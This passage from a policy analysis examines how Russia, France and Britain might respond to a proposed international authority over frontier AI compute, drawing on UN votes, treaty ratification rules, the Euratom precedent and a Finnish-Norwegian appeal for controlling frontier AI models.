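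Voting against the text did not show hostility to international oversight either. The United States said the text favoured particular technologies, and Britain complained that it lacked consensus. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said their objections were mainly procedural. Norway voted against it too, although its prime minister had called in September for countries to explore a new international institution for AI.

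Russia has been even less willing to discuss military AI, which its resolution excludes. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal talks on the subject in Geneva, with Russia and the United States among the five opposed, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Russia's ambassador has also said he sees no reason for further restrictions on military AI. Because military and civilian work can use the same chips, a compute authority could hardly exempt military AI completely.

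Russia has little AI compute to inspect, but it would probably want something in return for not using its veto, perhaps relief from Western sanctions on technology.

Russia's parliament would not block President Putin's decision. Both chambers have to approve a treaty of this kind, but in October 2023 they voted unanimously to revoke Russia's ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty, within three weeks of Putin raising the idea. Putin justified the move by saying Russia should mirror the United States, which had signed the treaty but never ratified it after the Senate voted it down in 1999.

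### France and Britain

France has come closest to making AI a matter for the Security Council. It argued in September that AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, which would bring the technology within the Council's responsibilities. If the Council accepted this argument, it would be nearer to binding measures, though the United States could still veto them.

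French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, compared AI to the atom and said the international community now had to regulate it. He asked countries to write common rules within the UN and establish a global mechanism to govern AI. France had already supported a joint statement on AI and security in December 2025 with fellow Council members Slovenia, Denmark and Greece, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. Barrot did not propose an authority that could inspect French data centres.

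France does, however, let international officials supervise important technology on its territory. Under the 1957 treaty that created Euratom, the European nuclear community, European inspectors check France's civilian nuclear material, most of which falls outside its voluntary arrangement with the IAEA. Euratom also formally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium. Britain accepted the same system from 1973 until it left Euratom in 2020. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to the most powerful general-purpose AI models and, if necessary, order a developer to withdraw one. The Act applies to the French company Mistral too.

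These are the best examples of a veto state accepting outside authority over a strategic technology at home. Both exempt military work, and both came from a union of friendly countries in which France has a vote and from which it benefits greatly economically. They show that France doesn't always refuse outside authority on grounds of sovereignty, but they are weak evidence about whether it would admit inspectors from China or Russia.

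Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that technology leaders were right to say they could not be left to prevent catastrophes alone. He wanted governments to make AI safe, make companies more open and prepare better for accidents. In February 2025 Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, partly because it found the text too vague on global governance.

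Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, for 2027. All five veto states are members, so Britain could use the year to seek agreement on shared tests or incident reports. The G20 works by consensus and has no inspectors. It might help governments agree on standards, but any authority over compute would need a separate treaty.

Both countries have been more willing to promise restraint than to accept UN demands for it. In 2022 France, Britain and the United States said that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9 for a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. France, Britain, Russia and the United States voted against it; China did not. The resolution was not binding, and three of those four had already promised what it demanded. A binding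 limit on AI training would require much more of them.

Approval at home would be manageable in both France and Britain. The French constitution requires parliament to authorise treaties that change the law or cost the state money. President Macron cannot stand again in the spring 2027 election, so his successor would probably finish any negotiation. In Britain the government has to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and the House of Commons can delay ratification repeatedly. Parliament would also have to pass legislation giving the inspectors legal powers, as it did for chemical weapons in 1996. A British prime minister with a solid majority could get both the treaty and the legislation through.

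### The Nordic appeal

The clearest call for a new international institution came from countries without a veto. On 21 September 2026 the office of the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), an appeal led by Finland and Norway. It asks companies to adopt open safety procedures, including compulsory tests before a model's release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. It also asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help countries in every region obtain expertise.

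The third request is that UN members build on existing bodies and explore a new institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The appeal does not mention compute, chips or data centres, and it does not give the institution any power to license or stop a training run. The phrase "enable verification" could mean anything from publishing test methods to sending inspectors. Mills describes the proposed body as modelled on the IAEA, but the text does not make that comparison. Although the title suggests control, the requests are mostly about standards and only ask countries to consider an institution.

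The first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, and the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Nobody signed for China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The appeal stayed open to other leaders, so a country that had not signed by September had not necessarily refused.

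Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten's signature may be the most useful one for an authority over compute, because the Netherlands is home to ASML and so has a practical veto. Jetten did not offer to use ASML's exports to support the new institution.

France's absence is the most surprising. Ursula von der Leyen signed the appeal for the European Commission, and two days later Barrot asked the Security Council for a global mechanism much like the one it described. France may have wanted to keep its freedom as chair of that meeting, or may have disliked the wording on verification. It had little AI compute to protect, but a verification body could one day ask to see French military computers, and France has always kept its nuclear forces away from foreign inspectors.
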